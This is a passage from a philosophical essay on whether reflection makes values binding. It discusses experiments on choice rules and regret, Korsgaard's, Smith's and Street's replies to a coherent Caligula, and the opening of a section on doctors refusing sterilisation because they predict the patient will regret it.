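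Those who persisted may not have followed the argument, which takes some concentration, or they may have followed it and rejected it because of regret. Someone who turns down a certain million and then draws ticket 1 will regret it for years. Drawing ticket 1 in the second choice is less painful, because she would probably have won nothing anyway. If the regret is part of the outcome, then "nothing" in the first choice is worse than "nothing" in the second, and her choices don't conflict. Whether a person has contradicted herself can therefore depend on how much detail she may include when describing her outcomes. A defender of reflection has to settle this before asking her to remove her contradictions.

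### Letting people pick the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck, who didn't argue with their subjects, first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They presented each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. A subject who accepted a rule agreed that, if the experimenters later drew that decision for payment, they would apply the rule for her instead of letting her choose. People usually dislike having others choose for them, so this was a fairly demanding test of whether she endorsed the rule.

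The six rules included transitivity. Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should still pick fish when the pasta has run out. Dominance required subjects to choose one gamble over another if, for every sum of money, it gave them at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum. Independence, which is closely related to Savage's principle, implies that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, should not change which of the two a person prefers. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would accept anything they were shown. About 85 per cent accepted any given rule, but only about 10 per cent accepted its opposite.

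The subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken these rules. People who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not accepted it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the experimenters showed each subject every conflict between a rule she had accepted and the choices she had made. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were.

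| Rule broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left as it was | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

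"Other" covers people who changed both the rule and their choices, or who changed their choices and were still inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not stand by it once she understood what the rule and her choices implied. By this definition, about half the conflicts were mistaken choices. This overall figure depends heavily on the mix of rules, because dominance alone accounts for two-fifths of the conflicts.

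Their definition assumes that the second decision is better than the first because the subject has more information when she makes it. Defenders of idealised reflection make the same assumption on a much larger scale. But by the second decision the subject has also been in the laboratory longer. People left 31 per cent of conflicts alone the first time a given rule came up for revision and 40 per cent the last time, a difference that may be due to chance. In another version, where keeping a choice for oneself cost 1 dollar, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which is almost certainly too large a rise to be chance. Tiredness probably caused some of the remaining inconsistency.

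The subjects who repaired a breach of transitivity faced the taster's problem, since they could reverse any one of three choices to fix it. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design the experiment to study which way people's choices moved. They chose gambles to produce as many violations as possible, so the pattern of repairs would have told them little about people's choices in general. We therefore know that most of these people wanted a consistent ranking, but not whether two people who started with the same cycle would have ended up with the same ranking.

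Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people and gave them a short test of cognitive reflection, with questions whose obvious answer is wrong. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the rule (36 per cent) as to drop the rule (17 per cent). Those who scored above average were about as likely to change their choices (27 per cent) as to drop the rule (30 per cent). The difference may arise because less confident people use the rule to settle choices they find hard. One participant wrote that the choices she switched were the ones that had troubled her most.

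### Why laboratories disagree

Changing one's choices to fit a rule is evidence of finding it compelling only if one would not do the same for a silly rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, therefore used Nielsen and Rehbeck's data to compare each rule with its opposite. People were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit transitivity and irrelevant alternatives than to fit the opposites of those rules. There was no reliable difference for the other four rules. In the online study of independence, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent.

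This is a good reason not to apply the average of 47 per cent to every rule. It doesn't show that the four other rules have no appeal, because so few people accepted their opposites that one rule had only seven conflicts to compare. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the rules people failed to enforce are harder to understand. Three of the four concern mixtures of gambles, and people can't recognise a mistake if they can't see why their choices break the rule.

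They also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. On average, those who had broken the rule changed about 21 per cent of their violations to fit it, against 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect was in the same direction as in Ohio but much smaller. The laboratory subjects there had corrected about 71 per cent. Some online participants were probably not paying much attention. Of all 451, 78 per cent accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent must have accepted both.

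Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favoured the rules. An opposite rule looks absurd, so it makes the rule beside it look wise. The coloured circles also gave nobody a reason to break a rule. They dropped the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and told subjects exactly which numbers each gamble would pay on, which made it possible to see what they would be missing. In one choice the gambles paid as follows:

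| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble dominates the second. Both give a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros, but the first has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least 9 euros and the second only 58 per cent. Yet someone who takes the first may get nothing when the second would have paid her 30. In an older study by Graham Loomes and colleagues, with payoffs a third as large in pounds, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the second gamble.

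Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people in Bonn on four rules, and showed each person all her choices under a rule before she decided whether to revise any. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, and the two were about equal only for dominance.

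This is good evidence that some people break these rules on purpose, but 70 per cent is probably too high. Subjects had to press a button marked "Make Changes" to revise anything. Someone who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and never pressed the button was counted as breaking it intentionally, though she may only have wanted to finish the session. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures have the opposite fault, because they leave out anyone who rejected a rule at the start. Those people were never offered a chance to revise.

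In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a third approach, with choices about retirement investments. They gave people the same choice in two forms, some way apart, and then showed them both forms together. Herweg and colleagues report that people on average revised their answers in the direction that independence requires. These subjects could see that they had answered one question in two ways without having to grasp an abstract rule.

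People often want to remove a conflict once they see it, but experiments differ on whether they give up the rule or change their choices. People in Ohio more often kept the rule, while those in Bonn more often kept their choices. Regret may explain the difference, but Herweg and colleagues found that people behaved much the same when a different layout made the possible regret less obvious. Both groups were reflecting, and neither had been told anything false. The choices also involved modest sums of money, in sessions of about an hour. Someone may take a conflict between her career and her parents more seriously, though that conflict will be harder to set out in a table.

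### When thinking makes a choice worse

In the 2015 study mentioned in the first section, the order of moral problems affected even professional philosophers, who spend their working lives looking for conflicts among their judgments and so have more practice at it than undergraduates. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other academics some well-known cases, including two in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone kills one, either by diverting the trolley or by pushing a man into its path. Which case they read first affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the other academics'. The experimenters made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The order effect was no smaller for them, or for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue.

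An earlier study by the same pair is more troubling for reflective equilibrium. The philosophers judged several cases and then said whether they accepted related general principles. The order of the cases affected those answers too. If the same arbitrary influence has shifted both a person's principles and her judgments about cases, the two may agree well, and she will have no sign that anything went wrong.

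Thinking can also lead people to choose things they like less. In a 1993 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students looked at art prints and humorous posters and chose one to take home. Some first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster, and they were more likely than the others to choose a humorous one. When the researchers phoned everyone three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues thought that people asked for reasons pick ones that are easy to put into words. The appeal of a humorous poster is easier to explain than the beauty of an art print, and for a while the students believed their explanations.

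Brandt could object that he meant a different kind of reflection, since his cognitive psychotherapy consists of repeatedly and vividly imagining the facts. A student who had imagined looking at the joke every morning for a year might have chosen the painting. The study was also small, and the choice was trivial. Even so, when people say they have thought something through, they often mean that they listed reasons, as these students did.

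Wilson and colleagues judged the students' reflection harmful by how the students felt about their choices three weeks later. That is a later preference, the kind of thing a forecaster predicts. A defender of reflection may reply that later satisfaction doesn't prove that a choice was good, since Harman's explorer will be glad of an expedition she should never have made. But then it is hard to see how an experiment could ever show that reflection had improved anyone's values. Consistency is not an adequate test either, because the taster can reach three different consistent rankings.

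### A theorem in favour of reflection

There is also a mathematical argument for reflection. Economists have long known that, under certain conditions, a rational person should expect to do at least as well by collecting free information before she chooses as by choosing without it. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result for thinking about one's own values.

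Suppose the 30-year-old values living near her parents at 50 and the career at 45. Living near them could mean living on their street or an hour away, but she has not thought about the difference. If she moved without doing so, she would be equally likely to end up in either place. She believes there is an even chance that, on reflection, she would value one at 70 and the other at 30. Otherwise she would value both at 50. If she doesn't reflect, she can expect 50. If she does, she can choose the better one, which has an equal chance of being worth 70 or 50. She can then expect 60, so reflection is worth 10 to her.

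The general result works in the same way. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she would give the two versions of her best option after thinking, let q be the probability she would then give to the first version if she took the option without specifying which, and let U₀ be the value she gives the option now. Then

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂] = U₀,

where E stands for the average over everything she thinks reflection might reveal. The inequality holds because the larger of two numbers is greater than any mixture of them, unless they are equal, and she thinks there is some chance that they will not be.

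London and Mohseni prove a related result about conflicting values. Splitting an option into finer ones may reveal a version that is best by both values, so that a person need not decide how much of one to give up for the other. The 30-year-old might find that her firm has an office in her parents' town, in which case the conflict was only apparent. If there is no such office, she still has to choose.

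London and Mohseni's main theorem assumes that a person loses a negligible amount by thinking. A separate result accounts for larger losses. If each further round of thought is worth less than the one before, a person should continue only while the next round is worth at least as much as they would lose by it. If the 30-year-old would lose 12 in time and worry by thinking about streets and towns, she should not start, since she expects to gain only 10. The people in Ohio who stopped revising after a few screens may have been following this advice.

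A less obvious assumption, expressed by the equals sign above, is that the value she gives an option now equals the average value she expects to give it after reflection. This rules out reflection that pushes people in a predictable direction, as it did in the poster study. A student who had read about that study could predict that writing down her reasons would make her like the humorous posters more, whether or not she found anything new in them.

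The theorem also measures her success by the values she holds after reflecting. Suppose a home on the street would really be worth 40 to her and one an hour away 60, but the reasons for the street are easier to put into words. After reflecting, she values the street at 70, moves there and gets 40. A coin toss would have given her 50 on average.

The theorem doesn't apply to the taster. It requires that a person's options can be given numbers, with higher numbers for the ones she prefers. The taster prefers vanilla to lemon, lemon to mint and mint to vanilla, and no three numbers can be ordered that way. London and Mohseni have shown that someone whose preferences are already in order gains by looking more closely at what her options contain, provided that looking takes little effort and doesn't mislead her. This result is useful, but it is closer to Lonnie learning about milk than to someone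 removing a contradiction.

### From real reflectors to a perfect one

A defender of idealised reflection can accept everything the experimenters found. Her view doesn't imply that an hour in a laboratory settles what anyone ought to value, because idealising is supposed to remove influences such as tiredness and the order of the questions. Inconsistent answers in the experiments don't show that there is no correct answer, just as pupils getting different totals for a long column of figures doesn't show that the column has no total.

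This reply is fair because no one in these experiments was a person who never tires and has considered every way of presenting a choice, so the results could not refute a claim about such a person. For the same reason, the defender cannot cite the students who corrected their choices as evidence of what an ideal person would do.

The critic answers that we would then have a standard but couldn't find out what it requires. We can check a pupil's addition of the column of figures and find where he went wrong, because we know the rules. We can also check whether the taster's ranking is consistent, but all three of her possible rankings are. If all three would also survive unlimited thought, there are several ideal tasters who disagree, as Lonnie's advisers could.

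The evidence gives little support for estimating what ideal reflection would conclude from people who come closer to the ideal. If careful thinkers agreed with one another more than careless ones did, we could guess where perfect thinkers would end up. But philosophers with expertise on the trolley problem were as easily swayed by the order of the cases as anyone else. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people with higher reflection scores were about as likely to drop independence as to change their choices to fit it. This is only a correlation, and the test measured a narrow skill, but the result gives no sign that better reasoners side with the rule when it conflicts with their choices.

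The defender also has to say which influences are distortions. It's easy to agree that tiredness is one, but harder to say whether fear of regret is. An ideal person will obey the rules if fear of regret is a distortion, but may knowingly break them if it is a reasonable concern. The defender can't leave this question to the ideal person, because the defender has to answer it to say what that person is like.

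She has a stronger case when people reach the same answer however they reflect, as nearly all of Lonnie's informed selves did about the milk. The 30-year-old can test this on a small scale. She could think about her parents first and the career second, then reverse the order a month later, listing reasons one time and imagining an ordinary day in each life the other. If she ranks the two lives the same way both times, she has some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on how she reflected. If she doesn't, being told that a perfect version of herself would know the answer won't help her choose.

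## The consistent tyrant: whether surviving reflection makes a value binding

A person's ranking may come out the same however she reflects and still be terrible. In a 1999 article about Christine Korsgaard's moral theory, the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. Ancient historians report that the real Caligula passed himself off as a god, so silly beliefs might explain some of his cruelty. Gibbard's Caligula has no false or unjustified beliefs. He knows how much torture hurts, and he doesn't think his victims deserve it. His aims don't conflict either, since he looks after his diet and sleep so that he can go on torturing people into old age.

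Lonnie's craving for milk would have lost its appeal if he had known what milk would do to him. Caligula, however, has imagined his victims' screams as vividly as Brandt's account requires, and he wants to hear them more than ever. If a value binds whenever it survives reflection, then Caligula's love of torture binds him, and he has a reason to torture people even when he would rather not. Hardly anyone wants to accept this, but there is a good argument for the idea behind it, that only reflection can give a value authority over a person.

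### Why a prediction can't make the decision

Korsgaard argues that other animals go after what they want, while a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether that is a reason to get it. For Korsgaard, a desire is a reason only if it survives this reflection.

In one of her examples, a lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds among his papers a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily destroy it, though she would hate herself afterwards. But she has read David Hume, and she thinks people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm. Destroying this will would do only good. She therefore sees her future self-hatred as a feeling she would cure if she could. She may be right to predict that she will hate herself, but the prediction doesn't tell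 her whether to burn the will. Noticing that she now cares more about being useful doesn't settle the matter either, because she can also ask whether usefulness is a reason.

Richard Moran makes a similar point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to quit and is now standing near the tables. If the gambler has broken nine of his last ten resolutions, an observer should expect him to play. But the gambler has to decide whether to play, which requires thinking about the harm playing would do him. If he says that he will play because he always does, he is avoiding the decision.

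The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that "ethics is not about self-prediction". He is answering the suggestion that people need general principles to predict their own reactions to new cases. He allows that there may be something in this, but points out that people can presumably make predictable ethical errors.

Korsgaard, Moran and Carlsmith don't share a single argument, but their points suggest this one:

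1. Someone deciding what to value has to settle whether the attitudes she has, or will have, give her reasons.
2. A prediction of her attitudes leaves that question open, because she can accept the prediction and still ask whether to go along with it.
3. Only her own reflection can close the question.
4. A value binds her only if it would close the question for her.
5. So a value binds her only if it would survive her reflection.

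Premise 1 is true of anyone who is already deciding. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why a person's reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the rest of her believes and does. Korsgaard thinks nobody could act that way because acting requires a reason, but this is doubtful, since people lock their front doors every night without endorsing anything. Still, someone who has asked herself what to value is no longer just watching. The argument doesn't apply to a Caligula who has never asked himself that question.

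Premise 2 is hard to deny, though predictions can still be useful. The gambler can leave his bank card at home because he expects to weaken, and Harman's job-seeker can treat her later gladness as evidence. But he also needs to think playing would be bad for him, and she needs to think her later self would judge well.

Premise 2 also applies to predictions about ideal reflection, which is a problem for those who defend ideal reflection. Suppose an infallible psychologist tells the 30-year-old that after unlimited thought she would put her career first. This is better evidence than the 70 per cent forecast, but she can believe it and still want to know what would convince her. The premise therefore supports thinking the question through, without giving special authority to an imaginary self who has already done so.

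Premise 3 is ambiguous. Only her own reflection can settle the question in the sense that nobody else can make up her mind for her. In the same sense, only a juror can settle how she will vote, but her vote doesn't make the defendant guilty. To support the conclusion, the premise would have to mean that nothing apart from her reflection makes one answer right, and the cases of the lawyer and the gambler give us no reason to believe that.

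Premise 4 rests on the idea that a value can hardly have authority over someone who would never see any point in it. This is plausible about what is good for her. If no amount of thought would make opera appeal to her, it would be odd to insist that she has a binding reason to go. The idea is less plausible when other people are involved. The pain of Caligula's victims seems to give him a reason to stop, even if he will never see it that way.

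Even if all the premises are true, they show only that surviving reflection is necessary for a value to bind. It may not be sufficient. Caligula's wish to torture people survives reflection but doesn't seem to bind him, so it is an apparent counterexample to sufficiency. Someone who thinks surviving reflection is only necessary can agree that the wish doesn't bind him, provided she can say what else a binding value needs.

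But by her principle, she also has to accept that the victims' suffering gives Caligula no binding reason to stop, because he would not come to care about them however long he reflected. Although she can deny that he ought to torture people, she can't say that he ought not to. Anyone who wants to say so must either find a fault in Caligula's reflection or give up the claim that a value must survive a person's own reflection to bind that person.

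### Whether Caligula must value humanity

Korsgaard looks for a fault in the tyrant's reflection. She follows Kant in thinking that morality comes from reasoning about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, on this kind of view, moral obligations bind all rational beings, whatever their interests or desires.

Korsgaard's argument begins with roles that people value, such as being a parent, a doctor or a friend. A doctor who cares about being one has a reason not to invent test results, even when she wants to go home early. She could give up medicine, or any other single role, but if she gave them all up she would have no reasons left and could not act. She needs reasons because she reflects on her desires, and this is roughly what Korsgaard means by humanity. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard concludes that "you must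 value your own humanity if you are to act at all", which means that Caligula must value his own humanity because he acts.

A critic could object that Caligula also needs oxygen to torture anyone, yet he can regard it as merely useful. Korsgaard can reply that oxygen isn't the source of his reasons. If nothing about torture itself makes it worth doing, it can be worth doing only because he endorses it, so he has to treat his endorsement as having authority. This is a good reply to anyone who agrees that value comes from endorsement.

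It is harder to show that Caligula must value other people's humanity as well as his own. Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as words are. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He can carry on, but he can't hear her question as mere noise, and Korsgaard thinks that in understanding it he acknowledges a reason to stop. This may be true of many bullies. But Caligula fully understands that his victim has every reason to want him to stop, and he enjoys the torture more because of it. He would contradict himself only if he already shared her aim of ending the pain.

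G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, offered a different counterexample. His Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and doesn't think suffering is in itself a reason to help. Sometimes the code requires him to do something hideous. He is tempted to run away, but he steels himself because he couldn't run and still be the man he takes himself to be. Unlike Caligula, who mostly does what he enjoys, the Mafioso has duties he hates. The doctor resists inventing her results for the same kind of reason that he resists running, so if her role binds her, it is hard to see why his code doesn't bind him.

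Korsgaard accepts that in one sense the Mafioso has a real obligation. But she thinks that anyone who reflects should continue until no question is left, and that the Mafioso would have arrived at morality if he had done so. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends her by arguing that her critics overlook how far inadequate reflection explains immoral action.

She may well be right about actual gangsters, some of whom believe things about their enemies that a little honest thought would correct. But people can also abandon a code of honour without finding a false belief in it. Bernard Williams suggested that we see a society's values as a place its members live in, and ask whether people can flourish there. Korsgaard illustrates this with the ideals of masculinity and femininity. People who reject these ideals stop calling traits masculine or feminine because they think the ideals stunt people, not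 because they have concluded that aggressiveness is feminine after all. A Mafioso who has buried two brothers might stop talking about honour for the same reason, but one whose code had brought him wealth, respect and a large, healthy family might not.

*The Mafioso Case* (2009) argues that immoralists are not fully autonomous, because proper practical reflection requires relating to others as equals. This would disqualify both the Mafioso and Caligula, but only because the requirement is built into the definition of proper reflection. Either man could ask what is improper about reflecting without relating to others in this way. If the answer is that other people really are his equals, their equal standing gives him a reason before he begins to reflect.

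### Would all rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would all come to want the same things. On this view, something is worth wanting for its own sake only if everyone free of ignorance, error and incoherence would want it. "Everyone" includes all possible people. If everybody alive happened to want only pleasure, that would be a coincidence, and other possible people might have agreed on something else.

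If even one person like Caligula could reflect perfectly and still want to torture people, then not every ideal reasoner would want torture to stop. By Smith's test, nobody would then have a reason to want it stopped for its own sake, even if no such person ever existed. Smith therefore had to show that ideal reflection would change a person like Caligula.

Smith expected argument to bring people's desires into agreement. As people changed their beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would follow, and he thought agreement would grow as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls this attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who judges acts by the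 total good they do, while Shcanlon comes to believe in duties based on principles that people could justify to one another.

Smith couldn't identify the ideal reasoner among them by asking whose premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that truth. He had earlier tried to rule out people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not say what these faults were without assuming which conclusions were right.

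In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) concludes that reaching wide reflective equilibrium does not guarantee that someone who starts with monstrous judgments will give them up. Two people may agree about what coherence requires and still end up far apart because they began confident of different things.

Smith's new argument tries to do without moral starting points. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in getting nourishment from its host. An agent is something that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them, and Smith thinks that an ideal agent would reliably do what it has reason to do, even if its circumstances changed. Its later self or other people might frustrate it by wanting something different. Its success is fragile if others stay out of its way only because their desires happen to suit its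 own, or because it is strong enough to dominate them.

Smith concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the ability to acquire knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. The ban on interference doesn't protect desires that require interfering with others, so nobody has to let Caligula act on his. Both wants are part of being an ideal agent, so Smith thinks every agent has the corresponding reasons, whatever he himself wants. Even if Caligula is coherent, he can be criticised for lacking these two wants.

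This answer is better than the old one because it doesn't depend on what Caligula would conclude if he kept thinking. But a tapeworm can be an excellent parasite without anyone having a reason to help it, so Smith needs to explain why the standard for agents matters when the one for parasites doesn't. He can say that anyone who asks what to do is already an agent. That is true, but Caligula can be an agent without caring whether he is an ideal one. David Enoch raises a similar objection to theories of this kind, asking why anyone should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but isn't subject to the standard.

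There is also a gap between what Caligula needs from others and what he must want for them. His plans are safer if other people want not to interfere with him, but it doesn't follow that interfering with them makes him act less reliably on his own reasons. Smith closes the gap by supposing that ideal agents live only among ideal agents, where nobody has to rely on strength or luck. He defers the argument that this is the best account of an ideal agent, though the answer to Caligula depends on it.

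### Street and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Sharon Street accepts that Caligula has reasons to torture people. Like Korsgaard, she is a constructivist, but she follows Hume. As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, she first describes what it is to value anything at all, without mentioning any particular value. On her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from what that person actually values. She thinks valuing things doesn't by itself commit anyone to morality, and that if human beings have similar reasons, it is because they happen to have similar natures and live in similar circumstances.

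On Street's view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realized that nothing else is fast enough. Someone with a nut allergy may want a bowl of chili that contains nuts, but her wish for a long and healthy life has more support among her other values, so she has most reason not to eat it. Caligula's deeper values could similarly bind him, giving him a reason to visit the dungeon on an evening when he doesn't feel like it, but he would lose that reason if all his values changed.

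Street tries to make this easier to accept by examining coherent eccentrics. The best known, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no strange theory about Tuesdays, and he knows how much the operation will hurt. Parfit thought him irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

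Street asks what happens to the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays when midnight comes and Tuesday begins. Perhaps his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets scheduling the operation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. On Monday he might have to hide the telephone so that he can't cancel the appointment the next morning. He seems less like one consistent man with an odd preference than like two men with conflicting preferences. Smith's new argument applies better to him than to Caligula, because a man who works against himself every week can't reliably act on his reasons.

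Now suppose his attitude doesn't change at midnight, so he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either. Then it is unclear whether he is suffering, and his choice no longer looks foolish. Parfit's supporters can insist that he suffers as much as anyone would and still agrees, while screaming, that Tuesday was the right day. In that case his choice does look like a mistake, but it is hard to imagine a person who hates what is happening to him and sees no reason against having arranged it.

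Street thinks Caligula is also much stranger than he first appears. A human being with his tastes would probably have some loneliness or fear that conflicted with them. Without that conflict he is more like an alien, and it is less surprising that he has reasons we don't share. We would have excellent reasons to lock him up. But an alien's victims suffer as much as anyone else's, so these points do little to dispel the thought that he ought to stop.

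Two other cases suggest that reflection isn't necessary either. In one, a person could save a drowning child without sacrificing anything but doesn't judge that she has any reason to. If nothing else she values gives her a reason, on Street's view she has none. In the other, from *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, someone at a café judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Street holds that people can't genuinely make two judgments that contradict each other so openly. On this view, the person has made neither judgment, so she gets no reason from either. Yet both lunches are cheap and nourishing, and it seems obvious that she has some reason to eat each.

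Street could point out that the diner also judges that she ought to eat something. But she doesn't need the soup for that, because the salad would do, so the rule that gave the traveller to Rome a reason to fly doesn't apply. A rule that gave people a reason to take any sufficient means would give her a reason to have the soup, but it would also give a hungry person some reason to kill herself, since that would end her hunger. Such muddled diners are rare, but Street can't dismiss the example on that ground when her theory has to cover Caligula.

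### A fact that reflection could miss

Realists think that Caligula has made a mistake. According to Smith, many philosophers lost patience with a rival view, emotivism, after the Second World War because it seemed too generous to the Nazis. Emotivists held that basic moral judgments express desires or feelings and are neither true nor false. On this view, argument could correct the Nazis' factual beliefs, but if the Allies and the Nazis disagreed about fundamental principles, only non-rational persuasion was left.

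A realist can say that Caligula is wrong about whether his victims' pain gives him a reason to stop. She then has to reject our starting assumption that he has no false beliefs. If there are facts about reasons, he can be wrong about them even if he is right about everything that happens in the dungeon. She may also say that his belief is unjustified, so idealised reflection should have removed it. But Caligula would have to judge for himself whether it is unjustified, and he would find nothing wrong with it.

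Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, illustrates the resulting worry with aliens who consider pain good in itself. We and the aliens find each other bizarre. If careful reflection can leave them in error, how do we know it hasn't left us in error too?

The realist can reply that coherence isn't enough for knowledge in other subjects either. Someone might consistently believe that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. We can't argue him out of it, but we don't conclude that he may be right. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowledge requires being able to persuade every consistent opponent, but it is less helpful in explaining how we come to know moral facts. Fossils affect what geologists believe. If moral facts have no effect on anyone, the realist needs a further argument to show that our convictions match them better than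 the aliens' do.

Realism also allows a value to bind people who wish it didn't. Carlsmith describes realist friends who believe a moral theory on which a vast number of barely happy lizards would be better than a smaller utopia, even though they think the lizards are a nightmare and would choose the utopia if they were free to. Anyone who thinks Caligula has a reason to stop, even though he will never see the point, can't reject this theory just because it feels alien to the friends, and would have to show that it is false.

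### Which comes first

Constructivists hold that a value is binding because reflection reaches it. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, describe the central idea as the claim that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Realists hold that good reflection reaches a value because it is already binding, so the result of reflection is evidence of what is binding. Plato raised a similar question in the *Euthyphro*, about whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it.

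The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that putting reflection first is attractive because it promises truths that are independent of our actual judgments yet have authority over us. But a constructivist has to say what good reflection is without mentioning the values it ought to reach. She can require consistency, complete information and a vivid imagination, all of which Caligula has. Carlsmith worries that an inquiry with nothing independent to find could reach any conclusion, even that we should make as many bricks as possible, and that reaching it would make it right.

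She could instead add a requirement that Caligula fails, such as treating other people as equals. If she adds it because other people's interests matter, then those interests already matter before anyone reflects, and reflection only helps a person recognise this. If she has no such reason, Caligula can fairly object that she added the requirement just to exclude him. This resembles Enoch's challenge to explain why anyone should idealise desires, but in Caligula's case the explanation affects the verdict on what he ought to value.

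Korsgaard tries to avoid the choice by deriving the value of humanity from reflection itself. Smith, in his revised view, tries to derive a similar result from what an agent is. If either derivation worked, a constructivist could condemn Caligula without assuming that his victims matter. But Korsgaard's doesn't show that valuing his own humanity commits Caligula to valuing anyone else's, and Smith's doesn't show why he must care about being an ideal agent.

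The remaining options are Street's theory and realism. Street's theory is consistent, but it implies that Caligula makes no mistake, even though his victims' pain is as bad as ours would be. Realists can say that he is mistaken, but they must explain how anyone knows this. Someone who is more confident that Caligula ought to stop than of any theory about reasons gives up less by accepting realism. They should then treat their own reflection as evidence of what they ought to value, which they can do without knowing that it would convince Caligula.

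### Forecasting Caligula

If Caligula has ordered torture on 99 of the last 100 evenings, a forecaster can put the chance that he will order it tonight at 99 per cent and will probably be right. But Caligula, like the gambler, still has to decide whether to order it.

She might look further ahead and find that cruel men usually soften by 60, when they sleep badly and have less patience for noise. But in Caligula's case this would be drift rather than learning, since he already knows everything the others could have learnt about their victims. At 28 he could reply that his riding will also be worse by 60, so a predicted change need not be an improvement.

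She could also predict what he will prefer from records of 1,000 ordinary Romans, 990 of whom would never torture anyone. She would then predict that he won't want to torture anyone, which is the answer we want, but only because the prediction is wrong about Caligula. In a city where 990 out of 1,000 people enjoyed torture, the same method would imply that the other ten should torture people too. Her original forecast is more useful as a warning to Caligula's neighbours, who have good reason to leave Rome before the evening.

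## Predicted regret as a reason to refuse sterilisation

Some doctors overrule a patient's decision because they predict that the patient will later prefer something else. Suppose Marta is 28, has two small children and wants no more. She asks for tubal sterilisation, an operation that closes or removes the tubes through which eggs travel to the womb. Her doctor accepts that she understands the operation and has thought about it, but he refuses because he has read that many women who have it in their twenties regret it later.

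In the 1970s, American gynaecologists commonly multiplied a woman's age by the number of her children and sterilised her only if the result was at least 120. A childless woman would have scored zero at any age, and Marta, with two children, would have had to wait until she was 60.

Regret is a serious worry because the operation is hard to undo. *A Defence of Voluntary Sterilisation* puts the chance that a reversal leads to a completed pregnancy at 20 to 70 per cent, depending on the method, and often below 40. Reversal is impossible if the surgeon has removed the fallopian tubes, although the woman can still try in vitro fertilisation.

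### How many women regret it

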